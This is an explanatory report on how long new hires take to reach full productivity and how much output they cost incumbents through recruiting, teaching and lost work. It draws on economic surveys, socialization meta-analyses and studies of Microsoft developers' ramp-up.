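# Onboarding ramp-up time and the productivity cost new hires impose on incumbents

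## What a new hire costs a team before becoming fully productive

Ramp-up time is the period between a new employee's start date and the day that employee produces as much as an experienced colleague in the same role. During that period, the employer gets less than full output from the new hire and loses some output from the colleagues who teach the new hire, answer questions and check the work. Psychologists use the term organizational socialization for how a person learns the tasks, role, people and norms of an organization. The costs matter when deciding how fast a team should grow, whether the team sells menswear or does AI safety research.

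In this report, a newcomer is someone who has joined a team but is not yet fully productive there. An incumbent is a team member who was already fully productive when the newcomer joined. Full productivity means the output of a typical incumbent in the same role, by whatever measure a study uses, such as sales, finished code or an employer's estimate.

Experienced hires still lack knowledge of the particular team they join, and their arrival can temporarily reduce its output. *How Costly is Turnover?* (Kuhn and Yu, 2019) analyzed daily sales in 118 menswear stores owned by one Chinese company and found that a store's total sales dropped for a while after a new salesperson joined, even when that person had already worked in the firm and the industry.

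### From the vacancy to full productivity

Hiring takes money and staff time before the new hire starts. Muehlemann and Pfeifer (2013), in *The Structure of Hiring Costs in Germany*, list the steps: the firm advertises the post, screens applications, prepares and conducts interviews, evaluates the candidates and perhaps pays an agency. Apart from the advertisement and the agency's fee, these steps mostly take staff time, and in a technical team much of it comes from people who would otherwise be doing technical work. The team also spends some of this time on candidates who never join.

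Kuhn and Yu estimated how much output recruiting displaces, which is hard to observe directly. Workers at the menswear company must give two weeks' notice, and regional managers then ask the store's remaining staff to suggest replacements. Store sales ran about 17% below normal over the four days around the notice. Kuhn and Yu attribute the dip to staff spending time on recruiting, and they estimate that it cost the company about as much as integrating the replacement into the team. Nobody recorded the hours spent recruiting, so the attribution rests on the timing and on managers' accounts of when staff help with hiring. The new hires were also replacing leavers in a job that people learn quickly. Recruiting is probably a smaller share of the total cost of a hire when the job takes months to learn.

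Once a newcomer starts, the employer bears the cost of the newcomer's own lower output. Aepli, Muehlemann and colleagues (2024) call this the adaptation cost in *The Impact of Hiring Costs for Skilled Workers on Apprenticeship Training*, which draws on surveys of German and Swiss employers. Even a skilled worker who knows the occupation has to learn the firm's culture and production processes and get to know the people. Aepli and colleagues multiply the number of days on which the newcomer is less productive than an average skilled worker by the average size of the gap and the worker's daily wage, then add the cost of any outside courses. They note that this method understates the loss if workers normally produce more than they earn.

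Incumbents also spend time helping the newcomer. Aepli and colleagues call this the disruption cost and count the hours in which incumbents give informal instruction and cannot properly do their regular tasks. Some of this help is planned mentoring, but much of it is unplanned. In the interviews reported in *Effective team onboarding in Agile software development* (2019), developers described colleagues who answered questions, explained parts of the work and helped with the task at hand, mostly as needs arose. Some interviewees also said they looked things up online rather than interrupt a colleague again, which saves the colleague's time but may well leave the newcomer slower for longer. A team can therefore reduce teaching time at the expense of the newcomer's productivity, or reduce the newcomer's lost productivity by spending more time teaching.

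The time incumbents spend reviewing and repairing a newcomer's work should be counted with the time they spend teaching. McConnell (1999), in *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, recalls mistakes by new hires that set back a whole software project. If an incumbent spends two days fixing such a mistake, those days count as incumbent time. Subtracting them from the newcomer's output as well would count the same loss twice.

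Leaving out informal teaching, one of the three costs, can roughly halve the estimated total. Muehlemann and Pfeifer counted only recruiting and the newcomer's shortfall, and estimated about 4,700 euros per hire from a 2007 survey of German firms. Aepli and colleagues included teaching time as well. Using a German survey from 2012–13, they estimated averages of about 8,300 euros for firms that train no apprentices and 9,700 for firms that do. Without teaching time, those averages fall to roughly 4,300 and 4,800 euros, close to the earlier figure. The match may be partly luck, because the two samples differ and all the inputs are employers' estimates.

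### A small example

Suppose a team of four incumbents hires one newcomer, so the newcomer ratio (newcomers divided by incumbents) is 0.25. Each incumbent normally produces 20 days' worth of work a month. The newcomer produces nothing useful in the first month, 4 days' worth in the second, 8 in the third, 12 in the fourth, 16 in the fifth and the full 20 from the sixth month on, so ramp-up time (T) is five months. All these numbers are invented.

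One incumbent spends 8 working days a month mentoring the newcomer in the first two months, 6 in the third, 4 in the fourth, 2 in the fifth, and then none. The mentoring load (m) is the share of one incumbent's working time that one newcomer uses, so it starts at 40% and falls to zero.

In the first month the team gets 8 fewer days of work done than it would have without the hire, and in the second month 4 fewer. From the third month the newcomer adds more than the mentor loses, and the accumulated deficit of 12 days begins to shrink. By the end of the fourth month the newcomer has produced 24 days of work and the mentor has lost 26. The break-even point, when the newcomer's total contribution equals the total output lost by helping them, comes a few days into the fifth month. In this example that is before the end of ramp-up, but with heavier mentoring it could be after.

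The definition excludes time spent recruiting. If the incumbents had also spent 10 days reading applications and interviewing, the team would not recover those days until near the end of the fifth month.

*How to avoid being a victim of Brooks' law* (Shape of Code, 2014) describes training as an investment of project effort that the newcomer's later work makes up for. Writers on management use the idea more loosely. *Strategy for the critical first 90 days of leadership* (Watkins, 2004) advises new leaders on how to reach their "breakeven point" faster, and a book by Watkins puts the average for a new manager at 6.2 months. Marshall, in *The First 90 Days*, a review of the book of the same name, objected that nobody can measure such a thing. This seems fair for managers, whose contribution has no obvious unit. Their breakeven point is also broader, because it compares everything the manager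 has taken from the organization with everything the manager has given. In jobs with countable output, the narrower definition, which covers only training effort and the newcomer's later work, is at least measurable in principle if somebody records both the mentor's lost work and the newcomer's output.

### Four meanings of "output falls"

People who say that hiring lowers a team's output may mean any of four things, and the example shows how far apart they are.

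Output per person almost always falls when someone joins who is not yet fully productive. In the third month, the example team of five produces 82 days' worth of work, up from 80 before the hire, but output per person is down from 20 days' worth to 16.4. McConnell makes the same point about a project that starts with five people instead of three, where each person produces somewhat less but the project produces more. A fall in output per person is a poor argument against hiring unless money or desks are the constraint.

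The claim that total output temporarily falls is stronger, because it requires incumbents to lose more than the newcomer adds. This happens in the example's first two months, when the team produces 72 and then 76 days' worth of work. In the stores Kuhn and Yu studied, when a replacement started the day after the leaver's last day, keeping the store at its normal headcount, sales ran about a third below normal for roughly a week. Sales fell about as much in stores left one person short. This suggests that new hires added little to sales in that week, although the comparison is rough because the short-staffed stores were larger.

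A newcomer can make a team miss an early deadline but beat a later one. If the four incumbents had promised 240 days' worth of work by the end of the third month, they could just have managed it alone. With the newcomer, they would have done 230 days' worth by then and finished two or three working days late. If they had promised 400 days' worth by the end of the fifth month, the newcomer would have helped them finish two or three days early. This assumes that the team can divide the work freely, which is often false. Brooks's law, the maxim that adding people to a late software project makes it later, is about this effect on deadlines.

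Whether a project meets its deadline also depends on the quality of the plan. McConnell sketches a twelve-month project that adds two people in month 11, moves its release to month 14 and ships in month 16 with features missing. The developers blame the new hires. McConnell asks of such cases, "later than what?", since nobody knows when the project would have finished without the hires. If the month-14 date was a guess, missing it is no evidence about the effect of hiring.

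The fourth meaning is a lasting loss, and the clearest case is a newcomer who leaves before the break-even point. If the newcomer in the example quits at the end of the third month, the team has permanently lost 10 days' worth of work on top of the 10 it spent recruiting. Beck, in *The Bet On Juniors Just Got Better*, calls the period before a junior programmer breaks even the "valley of regret" and calculates how many leave during it. If a fifth of juniors leave each year, 36% will have gone within 24 months but only about 15% within nine. The calculation assumes the quit rate and treats the whole ramp-up as the time to break even, and the post has a commercial sponsor. Whatever the exact figures, a long ramp-up delays the return and makes it less likely to come at all.

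A loss might also last because of how incumbents cope with it. *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime* models service companies in which management pressure leads staff to give customers less, and the lower standard then becomes normal. The same could happen to a team that checks finished work less carefully while it trains people and never returns to its earlier standard. This is an analogy, since the model concerns service quality rather than hiring.

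### Why small teams feel the cost most

If an incumbent spends eight days a month teaching a new hire, a team of four loses a tenth of its output and a team of forty loses a hundredth. Muehlemann and Pfeifer found, however, that the monetary cost per hire rose strongly with firm size. Onboarding is difficult for a small team because it takes a larger share of the team's time and no one else is available to do the teaching.

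A team of forty can usually find a mentor whose own work can wait. In a team of four, only one person may understand what the newcomer has to learn, and that is often the person whose work the others need most. *Software Solutions for Newcomers' Onboarding in Software Projects* (2024), a review of research on software teams, cites senior developers who said mentoring affected their productivity. *Onboarding in Software Product Lines* (2021) likewise notes that project managers have to give up some of their senior staff's time when they take somebody on.

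The supervisor weight (w) is the value of an hour of the mentor's work relative to an hour of a fully productive hire's work. The example so far has treated the two hours as equal. If the mentor's hour is worth twice as much, the hire reduces the team's output for three months rather than two, and the break-even point moves from early in the fifth month to late in the sixth, after the newcomer has reached full productivity. Surveys that value the mentor's time at the mentor's wage will understate this effect wherever pay does not keep up with the value of the work.

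Each hire also raises the ratio of newcomers to incumbents more in a small team. Two hires bring a team of four to a ratio of 0.5, while a team of forty would need twenty hires to reach the same ratio. Blatter, Muehlemann and Schenker (2012) found in *The costs of hiring skilled workers*, using Swiss data, that hiring costs increase with the ratio of hires to skilled workers, so the ratio matters as well as the headcount.

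A new hire costs a team more when the work is specialized. Jäger and Heining (2022), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, used some 34,000 unexpected deaths of German workers to study how firms respond to losing someone. On average, the remaining workers' wages rose, which suggests that firms could not easily get the same work from outsiders. The implied cost of replacement was larger where skills were specialized and the labor market was thin. A small team of specialists often meets both conditions, though the evidence is about replacing workers, not adding them.

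### Who has studied it, and what they measure

Several fields have studied onboarding, using different measures. Organizational psychologists mostly survey newcomers about how clear their role is, how confident they feel and whether colleagues accept them. The answers describe the learning well but do not measure output.

Labor economists such as Aepli and colleagues ask employers what hiring cost them and express the answer in money or weeks of wages. The samples include thousands of firms, but the figures for lost productivity are managers' recollections or judgments, so this report calls them survey guesses. Other economists use company records. Kuhn and Yu used daily store sales, and Sandvik and Saouma ran an experiment in which only some new workers received a mentor and tracked each worker's daily revenue. These results are measured, but they come from jobs where output is easy to count.

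Software engineering researchers rely heavily on interviews. For *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams*, Ju, Sajnani and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 Microsoft developers who were joining a new team and 15 managers who were taking on a new developer about the tasks newcomers get and how those tasks shape their learning. Interviews can show why a newcomer is slow, but only roughly how slow.

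Other estimates come from system dynamics, which simulates organizations as stocks and flows. Abdel-Hamid's *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimiliation* varied the rates at which a simulated software project loses, hires and absorbs staff, and measured the effect on the project's cost and duration. Such a simulation can compare hiring plans that no company would try side by side. However, the time a newcomer takes to become productive is an assumption of the model, so its output is not evidence of how long real newcomers take.

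## How newcomers learn a job, and how long employers say it takes

The earlier example assumed a ramp-up of five months. The real figures managers find usually trace back to guesses by executives or personnel officers in surveys. Psychologists have studied what newcomers learn, and from whom, much more closely than how long they take to learn it.

### What a newcomer has to learn

A good programmer who joins a bank can be of little use for weeks because she does not know how its systems fit together, which changes she may make without approval, or whom to ask about a failed payment. Researchers call this learning adjustment and divide it into parts. Task mastery is skill at the particular job and confidence in that skill. Role clarity means knowing what others expect and how much one may decide alone. Social acceptance means that colleagues treat the newcomer as one of them. Newcomers also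 have to learn the organization's norms and values, but researchers usually leave these out when they measure adjustment, according to *Organizational Socialization*, Hall and Paul's summary of the field for QIC-WD, an American workforce research center.

*Toward a theory of organizational socialization* (Van Maanen and Schein, 1977) describes six ways organizations differ in how they bring people in. The paper appeared in print in 1979, and researchers still use these six "tactics". The examples in the table are invented.

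| Tactic | Institutionalized version | Individualized version |
|---|---|---|
| Collective or individual | Ten graduates train together | Each hire starts alone |
| Formal or informal | Hires spend a month in a training academy | Hires learn by trial and error among experienced staff |
| Sequential or random | Hires learn testing, then small repairs, then design | Hires take whatever task comes up |
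| Fixed or variable | Hires know they will get their own clients after six months | Nobody tells them when that will happen |
| Serial or disjunctive | A colleague who does the same job guides the hire | The hire is the first person in the role |
| Investiture or divestiture | The team welcomes the hire's own way of working | The organization tries to break old habits, as in a boot camp |

Individualized socialization often means that the organization leaves newcomers to learn the job on their own. A small team that hires one person at a time cannot train newcomers collectively, but it can still set an order of tasks and appoint a guide. A course uses an instructor's time to teach a whole group at once, while a serial arrangement uses the time of an incumbent who could be doing the job instead.

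Structured onboarding may make newcomers less innovative. In *Socialization tactics*, Ashforth and Saks surveyed business school graduates four and ten months into new jobs. Those who reported more institutionalized, or structured, tactics had a clearer idea of their role, less stress and less desire to quit. But they were also less likely to change how the job was done or to try to, and they rated their own performance lower than graduates with more individualized tactics did. Self-ratings are weak evidence, since a person who learns alone may have nobody to compare with. Less innovation would matter more to a research group than to a call center.

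### Asking for information

Newcomers also teach themselves by asking colleagues, watching them and requesting feedback. One explanation is that people dislike not knowing what to do, so they look for information. In *Socialization Tactics, Proactive Behavior, and Newcomer Learning*, Ashforth, Sluss and Saks (2007) surveyed 150 business and engineering graduates during their first seven months of work. Graduates learned more when their employer used institutionalized tactics, and also when they took the initiative themselves. An employer therefore probably cannot rely on keen recruits to make up for having no plan, though the study found only associations and did not test this directly.

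Answering questions takes colleagues' time, but the socialization surveys record only what the newcomer gains.

### How strongly onboarding is related to performance

Bauer, Bodner and colleagues (2007), in *Newcomer adjustment during organizational socialization*, pooled 70 studies to test whether employers' onboarding tactics and newcomers' information seeking improve adjustment, and whether better adjustment improves performance, job satisfaction and retention. The results generally supported both links, but the correlations were small to moderate, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Information seeking correlated at 0.14 with task mastery, 0.17 with role clarity and 0.16 with social acceptance, and social acceptance correlated at 0.21 with performance.

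In the same year, Saks, Uggerslev and Fassina pooled 30 studies of tactics alone. Hall and Paul, summarizing both meta-analyses for QIC-WD, describe the link between tactics and performance as modest, and weaker than the link with job satisfaction or commitment. Help from existing employees, the tactic that depends most on incumbents, and support for the newcomer's own abilities had the strongest connection with good outcomes. Group training away from experienced staff had the weakest.

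In the newest large review, *New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization* (*Journal of Management*, 2025 review issue), Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues (2024) found 256 suitable studies and pooled 183 samples. Newcomers' performance, as rated by others, correlated at 0.38 with task mastery, 0.35 with social acceptance and 0.23 with role clarity. Even task mastery, the strongest of the three, accounts for only about 14% of the differences in rated performance. This correlation was weaker in countries such as the United States and Australia (0.21) than in countries such as China and Japan (0.46).

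The review also includes a path model, which estimates each relationship while holding the others constant. Mentoring and support from colleagues predicted all three kinds of adjustment, with coefficients from 0.12 to 0.27. A coefficient of 0.27 means that newcomers who report one standard deviation more support score 0.27 standard deviations higher on that kind of adjustment. Task mastery and social acceptance predicted performance, with coefficients of 0.26 and 0.21, but role clarity did not significantly predict it.

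Multiplying the largest coefficients at each step of the chain shows that one standard deviation more mentoring goes with at most about 0.13 standard deviations more performance. For the tactics, whose only significant route to performance ran through task mastery, the figure is below 0.08. Bauer and colleagues call mentoring arguably the most important influence on successful onboarding, and it does compare well with the others they tested. Its estimated effect on performance is still small in absolute terms, though rough questionnaires tend to understate real effects.

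It is also unclear how much of the effect is causal, since colleagues may be friendlier to a newcomer who already performs well. The way studies measure tactics adds to the problem. The standard questionnaire asks newcomers whether they agree with statements such as "Other newcomers have been instrumental in helping me to understand my job requirements". Bauer and colleagues object that such items may record how helpful the organization seemed rather than what it did. A newcomer who is struggling could easily give the same program a lower score. Studies typically survey only one person per organization, so they can't separate what the organization did from how it seemed to that person.

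### The first months in a team

Chen (2005), in *Newcomer adaptation in teams*, tracked the performance of newcomers in 65 project teams, using repeated data from several sources. The newcomers improved over time, most of all at the beginning. Their starting level and rate of improvement both helped predict the team's later performance. A poor start could also affect the newcomer, since early performance was related to later feelings of empowerment and thoughts of quitting.

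The shape of the learning curve affects how much output is lost during ramp-up, even if ramp-up takes the same time. In the earlier example, the newcomer produced 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16 days' worth of work in the first five months, a total of 40. Suppose the newcomer instead produced 0, 8, 13, 16 and 18, a total of 55. The newcomer still reaches full productivity in the sixth month, but with the same mentoring, the break-even point moves from early in the fifth month to the start of the fourth. These numbers are also invented, and Chen's result supports only the general shape of the curve.

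Because the curve flattens, it is also hard to say when ramp-up ends. An employer who accepts 80% of normal output would call this newcomer productive in the fourth month, while a stricter one would wait until the sixth. Respondents to surveys of "time to full productivity" choose their own threshold.

Many socialization studies start too late to capture the period when newcomers learn fastest. In the samples that Bauer and colleagues pooled, newcomers had on average been in the job for nearly three months when researchers first surveyed them. One exception is *Jumpstarting the Socialization Experience*, which followed 985 new hires at a large technology company from their first day to the end of their first year. Small practical things mattered there, such as meeting one's manager on the first day and finding one's workstation ready.

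Colleagues' expectations may influence how a newcomer performs. In *The impact of expectations on newcomer performance in teams*, Chen and Klimoski studied 70 newcomers to high-tech project teams, along with their leaders and teammates, over two months. Teams expected more of newcomers who had experience and believed in their own abilities. These expectations were linked to performance partly through the kind of work newcomers had, their dealings with colleagues and their sense of empowerment. A newcomer whose team expects little might therefore be given dull, isolated tasks and perform poorly, although a two-month study cannot show how long such a pattern lasts.

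*Getting New Hires Up to Speed Quickly* (Rollag, Parise and Cross, MIT Sloan Management Review, 2005) centers its advice on relationships. It draws on interviews, diaries and maps of who talks to whom in a variety of firms. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Turning Over Without Going Belly Up* reports that newcomers in these studies complained that they did not know the right people, and rarely that they had too little information. Those who built a useful network sooner performed better and liked their work more.

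A new engineer with 300 pages of documentation still has to find out which pages are out of date, and a colleague can often answer that in a minute. Rollag and colleagues call it a myth that a large dump of information gives newcomers what they need, and also that the best newcomers can fend for themselves. Their evidence fits the high correlations for social acceptance in the meta-analyses. Both have the same weakness, which is that able newcomers may find it easier to make contacts. Rollag and colleagues' evidence also does not show how many weeks a good network saves.

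### Where the quoted durations come from

One of the best-known sets of durations also appears in the article by Rollag and colleagues, which reports that new hires take on average eight weeks to reach full productivity in clerical jobs, 20 weeks in professional jobs and more than 26 weeks as executives. A footnote attributes these figures to a 2003 study by R. Williams at Mellon, a financial company with a personnel consulting business.

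According to PLANSPONSOR's *External Hires Take Longer To Catch-On*, 67 respondents to a Mellon survey estimated the time to full productivity in eight job categories, for outside hires and for people who moved within the company. *Strategic Service* (Kaplan-Leiserson, 2003) reports that two-thirds of the respondents worked in human resources, so they may never have watched a technician or a salesperson learn the job. The median estimate for outside hires ranged from four weeks for machine operators and similar workers to 26 weeks for executives.

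Mellon then used the length and shape of these estimated learning curves to calculate "unproductive days", and converted them into a loss of 1% to 2.5% of company revenue. Rollag and colleagues present the percentages as findings of the study, although the calculation was based on guesses rather than measurements.

The difference between external and internal hires may be more useful than the totals. Respondents estimated 20 weeks for an external professional and 12 for an internal one, and 25 weeks for an external manager and 14 for an internal one. People can be right about which of two cases takes longer even if they misjudge both lengths. The gap suggests that external hires spend a good part of the time learning about the particular company. It doesn't measure the exact share, because an internal hire may also be moving into an unfamiliar kind of work.

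The consultancy Oxford Economics produced *The Cost of Brain Drain* (2014) with the insurer Unum, which commissioned it. The study covers workers in technology, accounting, law, media and advertising, and retail. They earned at least £25,000 a year, according to theHRDIRECTOR's *The cost of replacing a 25k per annum employee*, and took an average of 28 weeks to reach what the study calls optimal productivity. HRreview's *It costs over £30K to replace a staff member* and other trade publications repeated the 28-week figure.

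Optimal productivity here means the standard the employer expects of the worker. This is looser than a typical incumbent's output, because an employer can expect less of a recent graduate than of a ten-year veteran. The number of weeks needed to reach it also depends on a judgment about expectations, so it is another survey guess. Output lost during those weeks made up about four-fifths of the estimated £30,614 cost of replacing someone, so any error in the number of weeks also affects the cost estimate.

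The averages varied widely with the recruit's background. COVER's *High earning staff cost £30,000 to replace* lists 15 weeks for people from the same sector, 32 for those from another sector, 40 for new graduates and 52 for people who had been unemployed or out of the labor force. This order is plausible. The article also gives 12 weeks for firms with fewer than ten workers and 28 for large firms. Very small firms might train people faster because everyone sits in one room, but they might also hire for simpler jobs, recruit more people with experience or accept a lower standard of performance. A small team of specialists therefore can't assume 12 weeks will be enough just because it is small.

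Watkins's figure of 6.2 months for a new manager's average time to break even has a similar origin. *On-Boarding* (2012), a newsletter from the training company LSA Global, gives the same figure as 210 chief executives' estimate for a typical mid-level manager. The executives were guessing, and most of them would rarely have seen such managers' daily work.

The newsletter then treats the number as a ramp-up time. It multiplies the difference between a 6.2-month ramp and a three-month ramp by a $100,000 salary and gets a saving of about $26,500 per employee. This counts all pay before break-even as wasted, but a manager who breaks even after 6.2 months must have contributed a good deal before then to make up for the early cost. Break-even and full productivity can fall on different dates, so 6.2 months cannot be used as T.

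Other surveys give much longer times. i4cp (2010), a company that researches workforce management, asked respondents how long people in their companies took to become fully productive. Only 45% of those in high-performing firms and 32% of those in low-performing firms answered 12 months or less. i4cp takes this as a sign that good firms get people ready faster. The difference may also arise because respondents at successful firms think better of their colleagues.

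Capitano, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *How long are newcomers new in different occupations?*, asked 161 board members of professional associations in 35 occupations how long newcomers typically take to master the required tasks and perform them efficiently, to know their responsibilities, and to fit in with colleagues. The board members estimated that mastering the tasks takes about 14.6 months longer than either of the other two. Occupations that demand a wider range of skills and knowledge took longer to master, which agrees with what Mellon's respondents said.

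The estimates for single occupations are too noisy to use for planning. Four computer and IT analysts gave an average of 30 months to mastery, with a standard deviation of 28. Five civil engineers averaged almost 53 months, and three mechanical engineers averaged about six. The estimate for certified nursing assistants was 37.5 months, nearly three times as long as for registered nurses. Some respondents may have pictured a beginner in the profession, while others pictured an experienced person changing employers. Several commented that people with experience in the field adjust faster.

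An IT professional could need about 20 weeks by Mellon's figures or 30 months by those of Capitano and colleagues. Both could be right, because doing the work as well as a typical colleague is a lower bar than mastering every part of an occupation. Taken together, the surveys suggest that an experienced specialist who changes employers needs several months, with a wide margin of error. Measurements of developers' output, where available, are a better guide than any of these surveys.

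### What colleagues give up

Most socialization research looks at the newcomer. Bauer and colleagues write that the main theories have largely overlooked the perspective of the other people involved. Some recent studies do consider established employees. Dunn (2017), in *There are two sides to every story*, examined socialization from the point of view of these employees, who have to adjust to working with an outsider. The news article *Established employees need adjustment period with new work colleagues* (2022) describes research by Liu and colleagues on how such employees react emotionally when somebody joins their team. These studies cover how incumbents react but don't count the hours they lose.

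The gap matters most for mentoring. A survey can show that newcomers with more support adjust better without recording how much senior staff time the support took. Two teams could report equally good mentoring when one spent two hours a week on it and the other spent twelve. The correlation between support and adjustment would look the same, but the second team might have been better off accepting a slower newcomer.

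Rollag and colleagues state that newcomers are at first usually a net drain on productivity and take up their co-workers' time, but the Mellon figures they cite cover only the newcomer's own learning curve. The survey durations don't measure co-workers' time either. A newcomer who takes 20 weeks to reach full productivity could spend that time being taught steadily or working alone with a manual.

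*Helping Trajectories During Role Transitions* (Zhang, Bamberger and colleagues, 2025) points out that people in a new role first rely on others for help and later tend to give it. A newcomer who starts answering the next newcomer's questions saves an incumbent some time, possibly before reaching full productivity. A study that measures only the newcomer's role clarity and task mastery would miss both this saving and the time incumbents spent helping earlier.

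## How long software developers take to reach full output

Software companies have a record of work that most employers lack, because developers keep their code in a version control system that logs who changed which files and when. Adding a finished change to the shared code is called a check-in. Many teams now use pull requests instead, in which a colleague reviews the change before it goes in. Researchers can count a newcomer's changes each month and compare them with incumbents' changes, instead of asking a manager to guess how long ramp-up took.

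How long developers take to reach full output depends heavily on what researchers count. A newcomer may finish as many tasks as an incumbent within a few months but keep progressing to harder tasks for years.

### What newcomers do all day

*Struggles of New College Graduates in their First Software Development Job*, by Begel and Simon, is based on 85 hours of observing eight graduates in their first six months at Microsoft. The graduates could program, write design specifications and persist with a problem, but they had trouble with communication, collaboration, technical matters, cognition and orientation. According to *The Struggles of New Graduates* (2008), Third Bit's notes on a talk by Begel, the main conclusion was that their problem was poor communication rather than weak technical skills.

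According to the same notes, the graduates read far more code, documentation and specifications than they wrote. When they worked on bugs, they mostly reproduced, reported and sorted them, and did less debugging. Version control doesn't record reading. A newcomer who spends a week reproducing a fault and then changes two lines looks almost idle in the log, even if the work saved an incumbent several days.

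Code is a partial measure of incumbents' work too. *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026), an account of how Microsoft measures its developers' productivity, reports that an average developer spends about 15% of the day writing new code, or 25–30% with testing and debugging included. Newcomers have more to read than incumbents, so comparing the two groups by their code is unfair.

Other researchers have relied on newcomers' own accounts. Sim and Holt (1998), in *The Ramp-Up Problem in Software Projects*, interviewed "software immigrants" and looked for patterns in how they got to know a project and its surroundings. Dagenais, Ossher and colleagues, in *Moving into a New Software Project Landscape*, studied 18 newcomers on 18 projects and stressed the value of a mentor and good documentation. Both papers compare joining a project to arriving in unfamiliar territory, which fits Begel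 and Simon's observations. Even a capable programmer can struggle for weeks because the difficulty lies in the particular project.

Begel and Simon reached a similar view in *Novice Software Developers, All Over Again* (2008), for which they shadowed new Microsoft developers over two months. They explained much of the behavior they saw as organizational socialization. In a later chapter in *Making Software* (Oram and Wilson, eds., 2010), they wrote that the best outcomes go with intensive mentoring in the first month. They based that judgment on close observation and didn't compare newcomers who had different amounts of mentoring. These studies can't give a ramp-up time, but they show why counting code changes misses part of what newcomers do.

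### Finishing tasks and finishing hard tasks

Zhou and Mockus (2010), in *Developer Fluency*, measured how developers' output changed with their time on a project. The number of tasks a developer finished per month rose and then leveled off, within a few months in three small and medium projects and within 12 months in a large one. But when Zhou and Mockus adjusted output for task difficulty, it kept rising throughout the three years they measured. Developers' tasks also kept becoming more important to the project.

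The gap between output measured by number of tasks and output adjusted for difficulty can be large. In a hypothetical example, an incumbent finishes ten tasks a month, each worth two days of an incumbent's work. In the sixth month, a newcomer also finishes ten tasks, but simpler ones that would each take an incumbent one day. The newcomer has reached full productivity by number of tasks, but adjusted for difficulty still produces 10 days' worth of work a month against the incumbent's 20.

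The measure a manager should use depends on the work waiting to be done. A team with a long list of small repairs gets nearly the full benefit of a newcomer once the number of tasks the newcomer completes levels off. If the team is held up by a few hard problems that only two people understand, the newcomer may finish plenty of tasks but take very little work off those two people.

Because developers' output keeps rising for three years, ramp-up time also depends on how experienced the incumbents are. In a team whose typical incumbent has been there a year, a newcomer who learns at the usual speed will match that incumbent in about a year. In a team of veterans, the same newcomer would need at least three years by the difficulty-adjusted measure. The second team would seem worse at onboarding only because its staff are more experienced.

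The three-year rise probably overstates how long newcomers take to become able to do hard work. Managers tend to give difficult and important tasks to people they already trust, so a newcomer might be ready a year before being offered one. The task count can understate that time, because a manager can keep the count high by giving the newcomer easy work.

Zhou and Mockus's figures suggest a rough range for routine work, from a few months on a small project to a year on a large one. The guess of 20 weeks for professionals in the Mellon survey falls inside that range. The comparison includes only one large project, so it is hard to say whether size caused the longer ramp-up.

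### Eight product groups at Microsoft

*Ramp-up Journey of New Hires* (Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues, 2015) is a much larger study, covering several thousand developers across eight Microsoft product groups, including Windows, Office and Bing. It used version control records from product releases between 2009 and 2014. Recent hires made up 14% to 49% of the developers in each group.

Rastogi and colleagues counted each person's check-ins, lines of code changed and different files changed. They included only changes to the main version of the code, which excludes practice and test changes. They considered a new hire ramped up on a measure when that person reached the median for existing employees in the same product group.

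New hires caught up first on check-ins, then on lines changed, and last on files changed. Rastogi and colleagues explain that a change to many files requires a broad understanding of the system. A new hire can learn how to submit changes fairly quickly and still know only a small part of the code.

For confidentiality, Rastogi and colleagues reported durations as percentages of an undisclosed maximum rather than in months. Any ramp-up time in months attributed to the paper therefore comes from another source.

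New hires took roughly twice as long to catch up on files changed as on check-ins. Across the eight groups, the median time to catch up was 32–45% of the maximum for check-ins, 45–81% for lines changed and 68–100% for files changed. If the maximum had been 12 months, a number chosen only for illustration, the typical new hire would have matched the incumbents' check-ins after about four to five months and their files changed after about eight to twelve.

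The groups differed little on check-ins and much more on lines of code and files. This makes sense if the procedure for submitting changes is similar across the company but some products are harder to understand than others. If so, a company-wide average would be a poor estimate of any one team's ramp-up time.

Senior hires, who had more than three years' experience, took about 20% longer than entry-level hires to make their first check-in. They also took about 6% longer to catch up on lines changed and 22% longer on files changed, but the levels differed by only about 5% on check-ins. Mid-level hires, who had one to three years' experience or a higher degree such as a doctorate, were also slower than entry-level hires.

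This result conflicts with the Oxford Economics survey, in which employers guessed that new graduates needed much longer than recruits from the same sector. One explanation is that experienced developers got harder work, which produces fewer changes per month. Another is that Rastogi and colleagues compared developers at every level with the same product-group median. A senior hire who spends half the week on design and code review could be as productive as other senior developers and still fall short of that median. The result is therefore good evidence that experience doesn't increase the rate of code changes, but weaker evidence about the value of the work.

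The study's categories may also have made ramp-up look shorter. It counted developers who had transferred from another Microsoft team as existing employees, although this report treats them as newcomers. If these developers produced less at first, they lowered the benchmark for new hires. The new hires also included former interns and people returning to Microsoft after at least a year away, who already knew something about the company.

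Individual output also varies from month to month. A newcomer may reach the median one month by chance and fall below it the next, so treating the first such month as the end of ramp-up gives too early a date. And half of the incumbents are at or below the median, so some adequate newcomers may never stay above it.

### Does an early first check-in help?

Rastogi and colleagues found that the time to a newcomer's first check-in, which many managers track because it is easy to record, hardly predicts how long the rest of ramp-up takes. For each measure in each product group, they correlated the time to the first check-in with the time from then until the newcomer caught up. The 24 correlations in their table range from +0.13 to −0.52, somewhat wider than the range they quote in the text, and most are close to zero.

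The negative correlations mean that people who made their first check-in later tended to need slightly less time after it to reach full productivity. They may have spent the extra weeks reading code that others had to learn later. The correlations leave out the time before the first check-in, so they don't show that checking in early is useless. A newcomer who makes a first check-in two weeks sooner and then takes as long as everyone else still reaches full productivity two weeks sooner.

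A follow-up by Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues (2017), also titled *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires*, examined whether new hires got up to speed faster if they worked near the core team or had interned at the company. According to Rastogi's doctoral thesis, *Empirical Analyses of Software Contributor Productivity* (2017), the median time to first check-in was 57% shorter for new hires in the United States, where most of each product's developers worked, than for new hires elsewhere. It was 33% shorter for former interns than for other new hires. The differences in ramp-up time were far smaller, at 4–8% for location and 5–10% for internships, depending on the measure.

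Rastogi and colleagues conclude that the benefit of an internship fades, but the percentages alone can't establish this because they refer to periods of different lengths. Saving two weeks cuts a four-week wait for the first check-in by half, but it cuts a six-month ramp-up by only about 8%, so the figures would look much the same if former interns kept their whole head start. Whether or not the benefit fades, an internship doesn't seem to spare people most of the learning. Companies also tend to hire the interns who did well, so some of the advantage may come from selection.

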